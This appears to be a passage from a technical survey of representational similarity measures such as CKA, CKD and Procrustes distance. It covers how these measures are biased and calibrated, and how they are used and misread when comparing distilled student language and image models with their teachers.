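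A researcher can usually record every unit in a student and teacher network, so this correction isn't needed. It treats the units as a sample from a larger population, so it estimates the similarity of the populations rather than of the recorded layers. Gröger and colleagues tried it on simulated layers with independent columns and a partly shared signal. The corrected score stayed near its maximum at every width, far above the estimates from debiasing and shuffling. The correction matters if someone keeps only a random subset of units to save memory. Keeping 256 units from each of two layers with 100 effective dimensions each would reduce the expected uncorrected score by about 28%. Keeping all the units and processing the tokens in batches avoids the problem.

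### How depth raises the best score

Many studies report only the highest score in a grid of layer pairs, such as the 784 pairs in the running example or the 72 pairs between a 12-layer teacher and a 6-layer student. Picking the highest score inflates it by an amount that depends on the number of pairs.

Let $\mu$ be the average chance score, $\sigma$ a measure of how much chance scores vary, and $M$ the number of layer pairs. If large deviations are about as rare as in a normal distribution, Gröger and colleagues prove that

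$$\mathbb{E}[\text{highest score}]\le\mu+3\sigma\sqrt{\ln M}.$$

The square root of the logarithm grows slowly. It is 2.07 for 72 pairs and 2.58 for 784, so the possible rise above $\mu$ is only 25% larger with eleven times as many pairs. For independent, normally distributed scores, the highest of 72 is about 2.2 standard deviations above the average and the highest of 784 is about 3.0 above it, by a standard approximation. With a standard deviation of 0.01, this gap between the two grids would be less than 0.01.

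These numbers probably overstate the depth effect in real networks, because neighbouring layers resemble each other, so 784 pairs give fewer than 784 independent chances of a high score, and because the theorem gives only an upper limit. The width effect is probably the larger problem in most comparisons of students and teachers. But the two effects add up, since width raises the average chance score and greater depth gives more scores around that average from which to take the highest.

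### Calibration by shuffling

Instead of relying on a formula, a researcher can estimate the null baseline by shuffling rows, which keeps the widths, the variances and the number of inputs as they are. Gröger and colleagues turn this into a calibrated score as follows:

1. Compute the similarity score $s$ with the rows correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of the teacher's matrix at random and compute the score again. Do this at least 200 times.
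3. Put the real score and the shuffled scores in one list and sort it from lowest to highest. With 200 shuffles there are 201 scores, and the 191st is the threshold $\tau$ for a 5% significance level.
4. Count how many shuffled scores are at least as high as $s$, add 1, and divide by 201. This is the p-value, which can't be lower than about 0.005 with 200 shuffles.
5. Compute the calibrated score, $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, and replace it with 0 if it is negative.

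A raw score of 0.80 becomes 0.33 if the threshold is 0.70, but 0.79 if the threshold is 0.03. A perfect score stays at 1.

In the earlier example, the true CKA was 0.25. With 1,000 inputs and two layers of width 1536, the raw score was 0.70 and the null baseline was 0.61. Using the unrounded baseline as the threshold recovers the true value, $(0.704-0.606)/(1-0.606)=0.25$. The actual procedure gives a slightly lower number because its threshold is a little above the average chance score. In simulations with 1,024 inputs, Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA. Debiasing is therefore preferable for a single pair of layers because it needs less computation, while shuffling also works for measures that have no debiased version.

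Calibrating the highest score in a grid takes more care. If we calibrated each of the 784 pairs separately, about 39 would exceed their own 5% thresholds by chance, and the best of them would still look impressive. The search itself has to be part of the calibration:

1. Compute the full grid and record its highest score.
2. Draw one random order of the inputs and apply it to every layer of the teacher.
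3. Recompute the full grid and record its highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times, then calculate the threshold and the calibrated score from these highest scores as before.

Using the same random order for every layer preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers, so each shuffled search has about as many separate chances of a high score as the real one. The same approach works for other summaries that involve selection, such as the average of the ten best pairs.

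The extra computation is modest with about a thousand inputs, because the similarity tables are built only once and each shuffle just reorders the rows and columns of one of them. Gröger and colleagues report that 200 shuffles for linear CKA took 20 milliseconds per layer pair on an older graphics card. At that rate, 784 pairs would take about 16 seconds. CCA and Procrustes distance take longer because each shuffle requires a new matrix decomposition.

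The guarantee of at most 5% false positives holds only if random pairings give scores typical of unrelated networks, which is why dependent tokens must be shuffled together as whole texts. Restricting the shuffle can also test for similarity within a subject. If the inputs are mathematics, code and logic prompts, as in the study by Fang and colleagues, shuffling only within each subject keeps code paired with code, so the threshold includes any similarity that comes from distinguishing the subjects. A score above it then shows that the networks are also similar in how they represent differences between prompts in the same subject.

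A network with random weights can serve as a control for how similar two networks would be without any training, which shuffling doesn't show. Armenta used both random networks and shuffled pairs when testing similarity measures on rescaled image classifiers.

### What survived calibration

Gröger and colleagues applied their method to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and three co-authors proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even when one network processes images and the other processes text. Part of the evidence was that larger language models had higher similarity scores with image models.

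The new study used 1,024 images with captions and 204 pairs of an image model and a language model. The widths ranged from about a fifth of the number of inputs to eight times that number, so chance agreement could be large. As in the original work, each pair's score was the highest across the two models' layers. The researchers calculated how strongly these scores correlated with the language model's capability.

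| Measure | Correlation with capability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance, converted to a similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |

After calibration, the trend in nearest-neighbour overlap was almost unchanged, while the trends in the other measures weakened or disappeared. Debiased CKA still rose with capability before calibration, which suggests that correcting for width isn't enough when a study also selects the best layers.

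Gröger and colleagues conclude that the networks increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. As further evidence, they report that CKA with a small-bandwidth Gaussian kernel, which depends on the distances between close inputs, showed no alignment after calibration.

The evidence against a global trend is less clear than the evidence for the local one. A correlation of 0.45 is still noticeable, and the result depends on the models included. In a smaller set of 48 pairs, the correlation for the RV coefficient, which equals linear CKA on centered data, fell from 0.92 to 0.31. The Procrustes result also comes from that smaller set.

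After calibration, all 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure, but the evidence that larger models are more similar weakened. Similarly, a distilled student may clearly resemble two teachers but have a higher raw score with the wider one only because that teacher is wider.

### Centered kernel distance

Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists, and that the same is true of the squared Procrustes distance. They study an alternative, the centered kernel distance (CKD), which subtracts the two centered similarity tables instead of dividing by their sizes. In terms of HSIC,

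$$\mathrm{CKD}^2=\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)+\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)-2\,\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L),$$

where each table is first divided by the number of units in its layer. A distance of 0 means that the tables are identical. Since the formula only adds and subtracts, putting in unbiased estimates of the three terms gives an unbiased estimate of the total. This doesn't work for CKA because of the division.

Xiong and colleagues propose an estimator that treats both inputs and units as samples. It uses Song and colleagues' correction for the term that compares the two layers, and Chun and colleagues' correction for the two self-comparisons. When all units are available, as in most student-teacher comparisons, correcting for the sampling of inputs is enough for all three terms.

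With $M$ inputs and with $N_X$ and $N_Y$ units, they show that the variance of the estimate is at most a constant times

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2,\qquad \varepsilon=\frac1M+\frac1{N_X}+\frac1{N_Y}.$$

This rate doesn't depend on the number of dimensions needed to describe the inputs, so the required sample need not grow rapidly for complex inputs such as natural images. If the units are also a sample, adding inputs alone eventually stops helping. Xiong and colleagues advise experimenters to record roughly as many neurons as they show images.

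CKD also responds differently from CKA to a large shared direction. In the four-input example, the plain version of $\mathrm{CKD}^2$ is 0.5. Multiplying $a$ by ten in both networks leaves it at 0.5, because the mismatch between $b$ and $c$ hasn't changed, but raises CKA from 0.5 to 0.9999.

CKD has the disadvantage of depending on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation in both networks multiplies $\mathrm{CKD}^2$ by 16, and two networks with identical geometry have a large CKD if one has larger activations. The researcher could first rescale both layers to the same size, but dividing by a size estimated from the data brings back some bias. Xiong and colleagues leave normalisation to future work and don't claim that CKD is better than other measures. Debiased CKA is still easier to interpret for a student and a teacher whose activations differ in scale.

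Xiong and colleagues also criticise calibration by shuffling, because finding an empirical zero point doesn't remove the bias from sampling inputs and neurons. This objection is fair when the aim is to estimate the exact degree of similarity. Shuffling is still the more practical way to test whether the best of many layer pairs exceeds chance, and Xiong and colleagues suggest a permutation test, among other methods, when CKD is close to zero.

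### Sensitivity of each measure

The null baselines in the table below come mainly from simulations by Gröger and colleagues. Width has almost no effect on RSA's baseline because the tables RSA compares include only pairs of different inputs, so there is no diagonal to inflate the score. In the same simulations, mean CCA peaked when the width was close to the number of inputs and fell at larger widths, probably because the number of nonzero correlations is limited while the average divides their sum by the width.

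| Measure | Effect of width | Effect of sample size | Effect of searching more layers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Baseline rises with the effective number of dimensions | Baseline falls roughly as $1/n$ once inputs far outnumber dimensions | Highest score rises | Debiased CKA for one pair; shuffling for the highest score |
| Debiased CKA | Baseline stays near 0 | Unstable and sometimes negative with few inputs | Highest score rises | More inputs; shuffling for the highest score |
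| Mean and projection-weighted CCA | Strong, especially when the width approaches $n$ | Needs far more inputs than units | Highest score rises | More inputs, then shuffling |
| SVCCA | Small if the number of directions kept is fixed | Baseline depends on the number of directions kept | Highest score rises | The same number of directions for every model, then shuffling |
| Procrustes distance | Unrelated layers look closer as they get wider | Unrelated layers look closer with few inputs | Smallest distance falls | Shuffling |
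| RSA | Baseline stays near 0 | Less precise with few inputs | Highest score rises | Shuffling for the highest score |
| Linear regression | Chance $R^2$ rises with the width of the predicting layer | Chance $R^2$ falls as $1/n$ | Highest score rises | Scoring on texts not used for the fit; choosing layers on separate texts |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Baseline doesn't depend on width | Baseline is $k/(n-1)$ | Highest score rises | The same $k$ and $n$ for every comparison; shuffling for the highest score |
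| Centered kernel distance | No bias with the unbiased estimator | Less precise with few inputs | Smallest distance falls | Unbiased estimator, with activations on a common scale |

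## What CKA has shown about distilled students

When a student learns only from its teacher's output probabilities, the training loss doesn't directly constrain the student's inner layers. Even so, image classifiers trained this way can develop representations closer to the teacher's than those of classifiers trained on labels. This often didn't happen in the language models tested so far.

### Learning from outputs alone

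In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained students in pairs that shared the same architecture, training settings and data. One student in each pair learned from the teacher's softened probabilities, while the other, the control, learned from the correct labels. The researchers varied the amount of training data, starting at 2% of the teacher's on CIFAR-10, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

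The comparisons between students and teachers used plain linear CKA on the features that feed the final output layer. Both students in a pair have the same width, so the width bias of plain CKA should affect them about equally.

On images, the distilled students had higher CKA with the teacher than the controls did, especially when data was scarce. The CIFAR-10 teacher and students were small convolutional networks, each with about 150,000 parameters and 160 features.

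On language, the distilled student's alignment was often lower than the control's. Here the teacher was a GPT-style model with 336 million parameters and 24 layers, and the student had 67 million parameters and 4 layers. Both trained on books and had a width of 1024, so width can't explain the result, but the large difference in depth might.

The researchers also compared students with each other. They trained one distilled and one label-trained student from each of three sets of starting weights, using the same fraction of CIFAR-10 for all six. The distilled students were much more similar to one another than any other pair of networks in the group, so learning from the same teacher seems to reduce the influence of the starting weights.

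But we can't tell from this whether the teacher's knowledge made the students alike, because the targets were also very soft (temperature 20). Training students on equal probabilities for every class, as Mason-Williams and colleagues did for a control, would show how much softness alone contributes. Lanzillotta and colleagues tested a similar kind of smoothed label, but only for its effect on accuracy.

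Higher accuracy could also explain the higher CKA on images. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training data, the control reached 35.4% accuracy and the distilled student about 60.8%. A student that classifies most images correctly will probably group them more like an accurate teacher does, however it was trained. To separate the effect of accuracy from that of distillation, we would have to compare distilled and label-trained students of equal accuracy.

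The results also depend on the measure. When Lanzillotta and colleagues compared features unit by unit, distilled students using ResNet18, a standard image network, scored 0.40 to 0.49 with their teacher, while the controls scored 0.51 to 0.52. For the small convolutional network, the students scored 0.78 to 0.79 and the controls 0.84. These lower scores for students don't contradict the CKA result, because matching the teacher's outputs doesn't require a student to put a feature in the same numbered unit.

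### Why matching outputs can align features

Let $\phi_s(x)$ and $\phi_t(x)$ be the student's and teacher's final features for an input $x$, and let $W_s$ and $W_t$ be the weights that turn them into logits. If the student reproduces the teacher's logits exactly, then $W_s\phi_s(x)=W_t\phi_t(x)$, leaving out constant offsets. For any two inputs $x$ and $x'$, it follows that

$$\phi_s(x)^{\top}W_s^{\top}W_s\,\phi_s(x')=\phi_t(x)^{\top}W_t^{\top}W_t\,\phi_t(x').$$

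CKA compares the same dot products without the weight matrices in the middle. If the outputs are equal and $W_s^{\top}W_s$ and $W_t^{\top}W_t$ are both multiples of the identity matrix, the two similarity tables are equal up to scale and CKA is 1. In general, these matrices are not multiples of the identity, so equal outputs don't guarantee a high CKA.

An image classifier usually has fewer classes than features. With 10 classes and 160 features, the logits depend on at most 10 directions, which leaves the student's features unconstrained in the other 150. Lanzillotta and colleagues suggest that the features may align anyway because of neural collapse, in which a trained classifier tends to gather each class's inputs around a single point and line up its output weights with those points. In their CIFAR-100 networks, with 512 features and 100 classes, the variance dropped sharply after about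 the first 100 directions. CKA gives most of its weight to high-variance directions, so agreement on the classes could be enough for a high score.

The language model in this experiment has the opposite shape, with a vocabulary of about 16,000 tokens and only 1024 features. If the features use all their dimensions and every direction affects the output, a student that matches its teacher's outputs exactly must have final features that are a linear function of the teacher's, and vice versa. CCA would then be 1, but CKA could still be low because the linear map may stretch some directions more than others. The low CKA on language therefore doesn't show that the student lacks the teacher's information. Running CCA or linear regression on the same layers would help settle whether it does, although real students never match their teachers exactly.

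This argument applies only to the last layer. To include earlier layers, Lanzillotta and colleagues computed CKA on the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly a network's outputs for two inputs respond to changes in all its weights. On CIFAR-10, this CKA followed the same trend as CKA on the final features but was generally lower, which suggests that the alignment is strongest near the output.

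### Layer by layer in the running example

Fang and colleagues compared their 1.5B student with six teachers, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the running example. They measured CKA before distillation, so the scores show only how similar the models already were.

The three 1.5B teachers share the student's lineage but were trained further with reinforcement learning. Before distillation, their CKA with the student averaged about 0.99 over the first 25 blocks and fell to between 0.89 and 0.93 at the last block. Distillation could hardly raise the scores of the earlier blocks, so we would learn very little from a high score there afterwards.

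The 7B teachers were far less similar to the student in the middle of the network. CKA fell to about 0.12 at block 13, was high again by block 21, and ended between 0.54 and 0.64 at the last block. These teachers have the same Qwen design and number of blocks as the student, although Fang and colleagues call them "cross-family". They differ from the student in size, width and training, so the drop isn't evidence of how similar networks with different architectures are.

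The three 7B curves also aren't independent confirmations. The other two 7B teachers, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B and AceReason-Nemotron-7B, were both trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with reinforcement learning, so we would expect their curves to look similar.

Much of the drop comes from the extreme units discussed earlier. Block 13 was still the lowest point of each curve with those units silenced, so the middle layers probably do differ, but 0.12 exaggerates the difference. The comparison also paired only blocks with the same number. Block 13 of the student might match block 11 or 16 of the teacher much better, and comparing every student block with every teacher block would show whether it does.

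Fang and colleagues did not repeat the CKA measurement after distillation. While the student learned from the 1.5B teachers, however, they tracked a related quantity, the squared distance between student and teacher hidden states in the last three layers, after scaling each vector to length 1. The training loss included this distance for the first ten updates with each teacher, with a weight that faded to zero. By the tenth update, the distance had fallen to between 30% and 39% of its first recorded value.

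After that, the student learned only from its teachers' outputs, but the distance still fell further, to between 13% and 19%. This suggests that output matching can bring late layers closer in language models too, at least when the student and teacher are closely related. The evidence is limited because the student's answers changed during training, so the measurements weren't all made on the same text.

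### CKA as a training loss

Researchers can also train a student to have a high CKA with its teacher by adding a penalty such as $1-\mathrm{CKA}$ to the usual loss. This is attractive for students narrower than their teachers because it needs no learned map between the widths. Zhou and colleagues show that raising CKA amounts to reducing a distance between similarity tables. With $K'$ and $L'$ as the two centered tables, the relation is

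$$\mathrm{CKA}=1-\frac12\left\lVert\frac{K'}{\lVert K'\rVert_F}-\frac{L'}{\lVert L'\rVert_F}\right\rVert_F^2 .$$

CKA losses were tested on nine teacher–student pairs on CIFAR-100. The table gives the student's accuracy in percent for three of them. In the last two pairs, the teacher and student have different architectures.

| Teacher and student | Labels only | FitNets | Teacher's probabilities | CKA on features | CKA on features and logits |
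|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, ResNet-20 | 69.1 | 69.0 | 70.7 | 71.5 | 72.3 |
| WRN-40-2, ShuffleNet-V1 | 70.5 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 76.0 | 77.2 |
| VGG-13, MobileNet-V2 | 64.6 | 64.1 | 67.4 | 69.0 | 70.1 |

Matching the teacher's features with CKA gave better students than FitNets or matching the teacher's probabilities for all three teacher-student pairs. However, the combined CKA method beat every other distillation method in the comparison on only five of the nine pairs, and its lead was less than 0.1 percentage points each time. CKA is therefore a useful loss, but other losses work about as well.

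The same loss can harm a student when the batches are small. Zhou and colleagues trained object detectors with three images per GPU. A student trained without a teacher had an average precision (the standard accuracy score for object detection) of 37.4, and adding a CKA loss on whole images reduced it to 36.4. With only three inputs and thousands of activations per input, plain CKA can be close to 1 even for unrelated layers, so the loss contains very little information about the teacher.

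Cutting each activation map into patches and comparing the patches raised average precision to 40.3. Part of this gain may not come from CKA, because the same change raised the score of ordinary distillation from 37.2 to 39.3.

The patch version performs very badly in image classification when teacher and student have different architectures, according to Zhou and colleagues. They suggest that the patches of two such networks contain more dissimilar information. CKA on whole feature maps only requires both networks to represent the same images as similar, and it worked for the pairs with different architectures in the table.

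### CKA against Procrustes distance

Sayantan Dasgupta and Trevor Cohn used CKA to train language models in *Improving Language Model Distillation through Hidden State Matching* (2025). According to Bhattarai and colleagues, they found that CKA did better than a learned linear projection across model sizes and tasks. One of the models was BERT, which reads a whole text at once. On CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, BERT students scored 50.2 with CKA and 46.5 with a projection.

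Bhattarai and colleagues then compared CKA with Procrustes distance as a loss for distilling BERT-large, which has 24 layers, into a smaller BERT. They matched layer 12 of the teacher with layer 6 of the student and tested the student on CoLA, RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) and MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same). The table gives a correlation score for CoLA and accuracy in percent for RTE and MRPC.

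| Training signal | CoLA | RTE | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 51.0 | 61.7 | 81.6 |
| Labels and teacher's probabilities | 51.5 | 63.9 | 81.3 |
| Both of these and CKA | 52.0 | 64.6 | 81.3 |
| Both of these and Procrustes distance | 55.0 | 65.7 | 83.5 |
| CKA alone | 10.7 | 47.3 | 68.3 |
| Procrustes distance alone | 11.9 | 56.3 | 68.3 |

Procrustes distance gave the best student on all three tasks, while CKA improved little on using the teacher's probabilities alone. Some of the differences are very small. RTE's standard validation set has 277 examples, so the gap between 64.6% and 65.7% is only three answers. The significance test that Bhattarai and colleagues describe compares each student with the one trained on labels, so it doesn't establish that Procrustes distance is better than CKA.

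The choice between CKA and Procrustes distance mattered even less for larger models. With OPT-13B as the teacher and OPT-1.3B as the student, the researchers matched only the last layers and scored the students' answers to instructions by their overlap with reference answers. On three test sets, the students scored 11.00, 17.57 and 8.30 with CKA, and 11.11, 17.59 and 8.33 with Procrustes distance. Both did better than MiniLLM, an output-based method, which scored 10.83, 15.50 and 7.34.

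A third loss, the plain difference between the two tables of dot products, scored 11.07, 17.60 and 8.31. These scores are unsurprisingly close to CKA's, because CKA measures the same difference after centering and rescaling the tables.

Bhattarai and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for Procrustes distance. They construct a teacher whose table of dot products differs from the student's even though the two have a high CKA. But their construction only shrinks the teacher's activations and adds the same constant vector to each. Centering removes the constant and normalising removes the shrinkage, so a Procrustes distance that uses both would also miss the difference. A better reason to prefer Procrustes distance is that CKA gives little weight to directions in which the activations vary little.

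### Whether similarity makes students better

On images, Lanzillotta and colleagues found a strong correlation between a distilled student's CKA with its teacher and its gain in accuracy over the control, across different amounts of data and temperatures. This doesn't show that higher CKA caused the gain, since learning the classes better could raise both.

In the language experiments, by contrast, distillation lowered the students' prediction error on the books when data was scarce, even though their alignment was often below the control's. This comparison is indirect because the published error and alignment curves come from different model sizes. Still, a student can apparently benefit from a teacher without having high CKA with it.

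A more direct test is to train the student on similarity and see whether it improves. In the BERT experiment, students trained on similarity alone scored barely above the 68.0% guessing baseline on MRPC. This is weak evidence against similarity training, because the loss gives the final classifier no training signal, so the student never learns to turn its representations into answers. A fairer test would train a classifier on the finished representations.

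Fang and colleagues avoided this problem because their student could already answer questions. They summarised each student's benchmark results in one number, where 0 is the starting student's performance and 1 is the best teacher's score on every benchmark. The two columns cover different sets of benchmarks, so scores can only be compared within a column.

| Training signal | 1.5B teachers | 7B teachers |
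|---|---|---|
| Teachers' probabilities only | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Hidden states only, last layer | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Hidden states only, last three layers | 0.73 | Not tested |
| Hidden states only, all layers | 0.64 | Not tested |
| Probabilities and last three layers, with the hidden-state loss fading out | 1.05 | 0.25 |

Matching hidden states was enough to transfer much of the ability of closely related teachers, but with the 7B teachers it left the student slightly worse than before. A likely reason is the linear map between the two widths. The loss compares the teacher's hidden state with the student's hidden state after the map, while the student's output layer takes the hidden state from before the map. Training can therefore improve the match without improving the student's answers.

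With the 1.5B teachers, matching all 28 layers gave a worse student than matching the last three. Keeping the hidden-state loss at full strength throughout training, instead of letting it fade, lowered the combined score from 1.05 to 0.94. The schedule also changed the weight on the teachers' probabilities, so the hidden-state loss may not explain the whole difference. Still, these results suggest that hidden-state matching works best as a temporary aid to learning from outputs.

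### Why an optimised score is weak evidence

When the training loss includes CKA, a high CKA is weak evidence that the student represents inputs as the teacher does. Zhou and colleagues plot the CKA between student and teacher logits during training and conclude from its rise that their method narrows the gap between the models. But their loss directly rewards a higher CKA between these logits, so the rise mainly shows that the optimiser worked.

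A student can raise its CKA score without learning anything from the teacher. In the four-input example, the student has features a and b, the teacher has a and c, and CKA is 0.5. If the student deletes b, CKA rises to 0.71, even though the student still lacks c and has lost one of its own features. Normalised Procrustes distance also improves, from 1 to 0.77, so switching to that measure wouldn't expose the problem.

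Linear regression would show no progress, because the student explains half of the teacher's variance both before and after it deletes b. Measuring CKA on new inputs doesn't help, because b is missing on those inputs too.

Bhattarai and colleagues showed a similar failure in a simulation. They created 22,026 teacher vectors in 1,000 dimensions, nearly at right angles to one another, and projected them into 500 dimensions to get the student's vectors. They then adjusted the student's vectors directly, in batches of 256, to improve one measure at a time. Afterward, they estimated how many of the student's vectors were still nearly at right angles to each other, as the teacher's were.

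Optimising CKA brought the score close to 1, while the number of such vectors fell considerably. Optimising Procrustes distance preserved far more of them, and CKA also approached 1. CKA therefore couldn't distinguish a student that had kept the teacher's structure from one that had lost much of it. The small batches probably contributed, since two unrelated layers of these widths would have a plain CKA of around 0.7 on 256 inputs.

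A student trained with a CKA loss needs to be checked in a way that its training didn't directly optimize. Two good checks are predicting the teacher's activations from the student's on unseen texts and comparing layers that the loss didn't include. Running the same checks on a student trained without the CKA loss would show how much of any improvement came from that loss.

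## When similarity scores mislead

Debiasing and shuffling correct errors from wide layers, deep networks and small samples. Even after these corrections, a high score may come from something trivial, such as the background colour of a few images. A score can also measure the similarity of two layers accurately without showing that the student has lost one of its teacher's abilities.

### A few inputs can produce most of the score

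The bright squares in the CKA heatmaps of large image networks come from one dominant direction that many layers share. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced this direction to a small group of images.

The researchers trained a very deep network, ResNet-164, on CIFAR-10 and measured how far each test image lay along the dominant direction. Most images had small values, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. These dominant images had blue backgrounds in one training run and white backgrounds in another run of the same architecture. The researchers then made plain images by copying a single background pixel across the whole picture. In the first network, a plain blue image produced even larger activations than the original photograph, while a plain white image produced much smaller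 ones. The second network showed the opposite pattern.

Removing the 10% most dominant images from the comparison eliminated the bright square in all three training runs the researchers examined, and in one run removing 1% was enough. The high CKA between these layers therefore came from a few images with similar backgrounds and was a poor measure of how similarly the layers represented the rest. A student and teacher could likewise have a low CKA because one responds strongly to blue backgrounds and the other to white ones, even if they treat most images alike.

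Debiased CKA doesn't solve this problem. It leaves out each image's dot product with itself, but the dominant images also have large dot products with one another because their activations point in similar directions. Nguyen and colleagues used the unbiased estimator and still found the squares.

In a language model, the dominant inputs may be particular tokens, such as the first token of a text. Suppose that every text has 100 tokens and that, in both models, the first token's activation vector is ten times the median length and always points in the same direction. If the other tokens vary equally along 50 directions, none of which the two models share, CKA is still about 0.98. Almost all of this score comes from both models treating the first token differently from the others.

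A simple check is to rank the rows by the length of their activation vectors and recompute the score after removing the top 1% and again after removing the top 10%. The researcher has to remove the same rows from both matrices, even those that are extreme in only one model.

### Moving CKA without changing behaviour

Two layers can have a low CKA even if the same classifier works equally well on both. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens when some of the inputs move together in one direction. Take a centered activation matrix, leave a fraction $\rho$ of the inputs where they are, and move all the others a distance $c$ in the same direction. As $c$ grows, the CKA between the original matrix and the altered one approaches

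$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}}\cdot\sqrt{\gamma}.$$

Here $m$ is the mean activation vector of the inputs that stayed in place, $\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}$ is the average squared length of all the original activation vectors, and $\gamma$ is the participation ratio, the effective number of dimensions.

In the four-input example, the student has features a and b. Suppose we move inputs 1 and 2, for which a is 1, further and further along a. Half of the inputs stay in place, so the first factor is 1. The inputs that stay in place have mean $(-1,0)$ and average squared length 2, and $\gamma$ is 2, so CKA approaches $1\times\tfrac12\times\sqrt2\approx0.71$. A classifier that uses only the sign of a would still sort all four inputs correctly.

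The same formula applies to a single outlier, which can lower CKA much more. With 10,000 inputs and 100 equally important directions, moving one typical input far enough would reduce CKA to about 0.001. But the input would have to move about 40 times the typical activation length before CKA fell even to 0.5, so one outlier is a smaller risk than a group of inputs that move together.

Davari and colleagues tested both cases on a nine-layer image network. At the last hidden layer, they found linear boundaries that separated the activations of 10,000 training images by class with about 91% accuracy. They then moved one class's activations further away without crossing any boundary. CKA between the original and altered activations fell quickly towards 0, although the same boundaries still classified more than 90% of the images correctly in both versions. Moving a single image's activations also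 lowered CKA, but they had to move much further.

The researchers also changed a whole network's CKA heatmap through training. They started with a network that classified 85.9% of the test images correctly and trained it with two losses. A distillation loss kept its outputs close to the original network's, and a second loss pulled the CKA between its layers towards a chosen target.

| Target for linear CKA | Accuracy afterwards |
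|---|---|
| High between the first and last layers | 85.4% |
| High between all layers | 85.5% |
| Low between all layers | 85.4% |

Networks can be trained to produce CKA heatmaps that look like a Christmas tree or a carrot, with almost no loss of accuracy. In wide ResNet-34 networks, this kind of training removed the bright squares from the heatmap and reproduced the heatmap of a narrow network. In the network trained to have high CKA between all layers, the representations of some images from a single class had moved far away from the rest, although the training objective did not specify moving a group of images.

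The distillation loss in effect makes each altered network a student of the original, so a student can match its teacher's accuracy with almost any internal heatmap. But these students were trained towards an unusual target that ordinary training doesn't reward. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of the changes they studied may not occur in many applications. They urge particular caution when nobody knows how a model was trained, which is common with models downloaded from the internet.

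Changing the kernel helps only partly. In a simulation with two clouds of points, moving one cloud reduced both linear CKA and Gaussian CKA with a wide bandwidth to below 0.2. Gaussian CKA with a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance didn't change, because the nearest neighbours within each cloud stayed the same. But *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* found that this narrow kernel needed 30,000 images for a stable score, compared with 10,000 for linear CKA, and that its score depended more on the particular images chosen.

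CKA can also stay high after a real change, if the change is small. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) uses CKA to compare a language model's activations with and without a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's text. It derives that, for a small change $E$ to the activations $X$,

$$1-\mathrm{CKA}\lesssim\frac{2\lVert E\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F}.$$

The largest possible drop in CKA grows with the square of the change in activations, so halving the change cuts the largest possible drop to a quarter. Suppose we add pattern c, at a tenth of the size of b, to the student's second unit. The activations change by 7% of their norm, but their CKA with the original activations is still 0.995. Doubling the added pattern lowers CKA to 0.98.

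This matters when we compare a distilled student with the same student before distillation. Yu and colleagues measured changes of only 7 to 12%. CKA could be very close to 1 after changes that small, even if they explained all of the student's improvement. Subtracting one network's activations from the other's is a more sensitive test.

### When the inputs cause the similarity

CKA can give the early layers of two networks a high similarity score even if neither network has learned anything, because early layers largely reflect the inputs. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* with four versions of ResNet-18. They made two effectively random networks by adding large amounts of noise to the weights of a trained one. The other two were a network trained on ImageNet and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which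 we would expect to have similar early layers.

At the first layer, CKA was 0.99 for the two random networks and 0.95 for the trained pair. The small sample of 20 images probably inflated both scores, but it doesn't explain why the random pair scored higher.

To correct for the inputs, Cui and colleagues build a third similarity table, $K^0$, from the raw pixels. They then subtract as much of it as possible from each network's table $K$:

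$$K_{\text{corrected}}=K-\alpha K^0,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\sum_{ij}K^0_{ij}K_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}(K^0_{ij})^2}.$$

They remove any negative eigenvalues, which a valid similarity table can't have, and then compute CKA on the corrected tables. The random pair's score falls to 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72, which is the expected order.

In the four-input example, the student has a and b, the teacher has a and c, and CKA is 0.5. If the raw inputs already differ along a, the correction removes a from both tables, leaving only b and c, so the score falls to 0. This is the right result if both networks merely passed a along from the input. But if the task depends on a and both networks learned to preserve it, the correction has removed a real similarity.

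Cui and colleagues also tested whether the correction helps to distinguish trained networks from random ones. They compared an ImageNet network with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and counted how many of these pairs scored clearly above pairs of random networks. They made the random networks by either adding noise to the trained weights or shuffling them. At the fourth of eight blocks, using plain CKA, none of the 50 pairs scored clearly above the networks with added noise, and 28% scored clearly above the shuffled ones. With the correction, all 50 pairs scored clearly above both kinds. From the fifth block onwards, no more than 4% did with either version, so the correction is useful mainly in the early part of a network.

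*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) shows that the correction can't remove every effect of the inputs. Suppose the inputs are pictures of a bar at every possible angle, and one network responds to each picture exactly as another responds to the same bar turned by 30 degrees. Their similarity tables can differ even though both networks describe the set of pictures equally well. Turning all the bars doesn't change the input table, so the correction subtracts the same amount from both tables and leaves their difference unchanged. This problem matters more for experiments with highly regular stimuli than for ordinary text.

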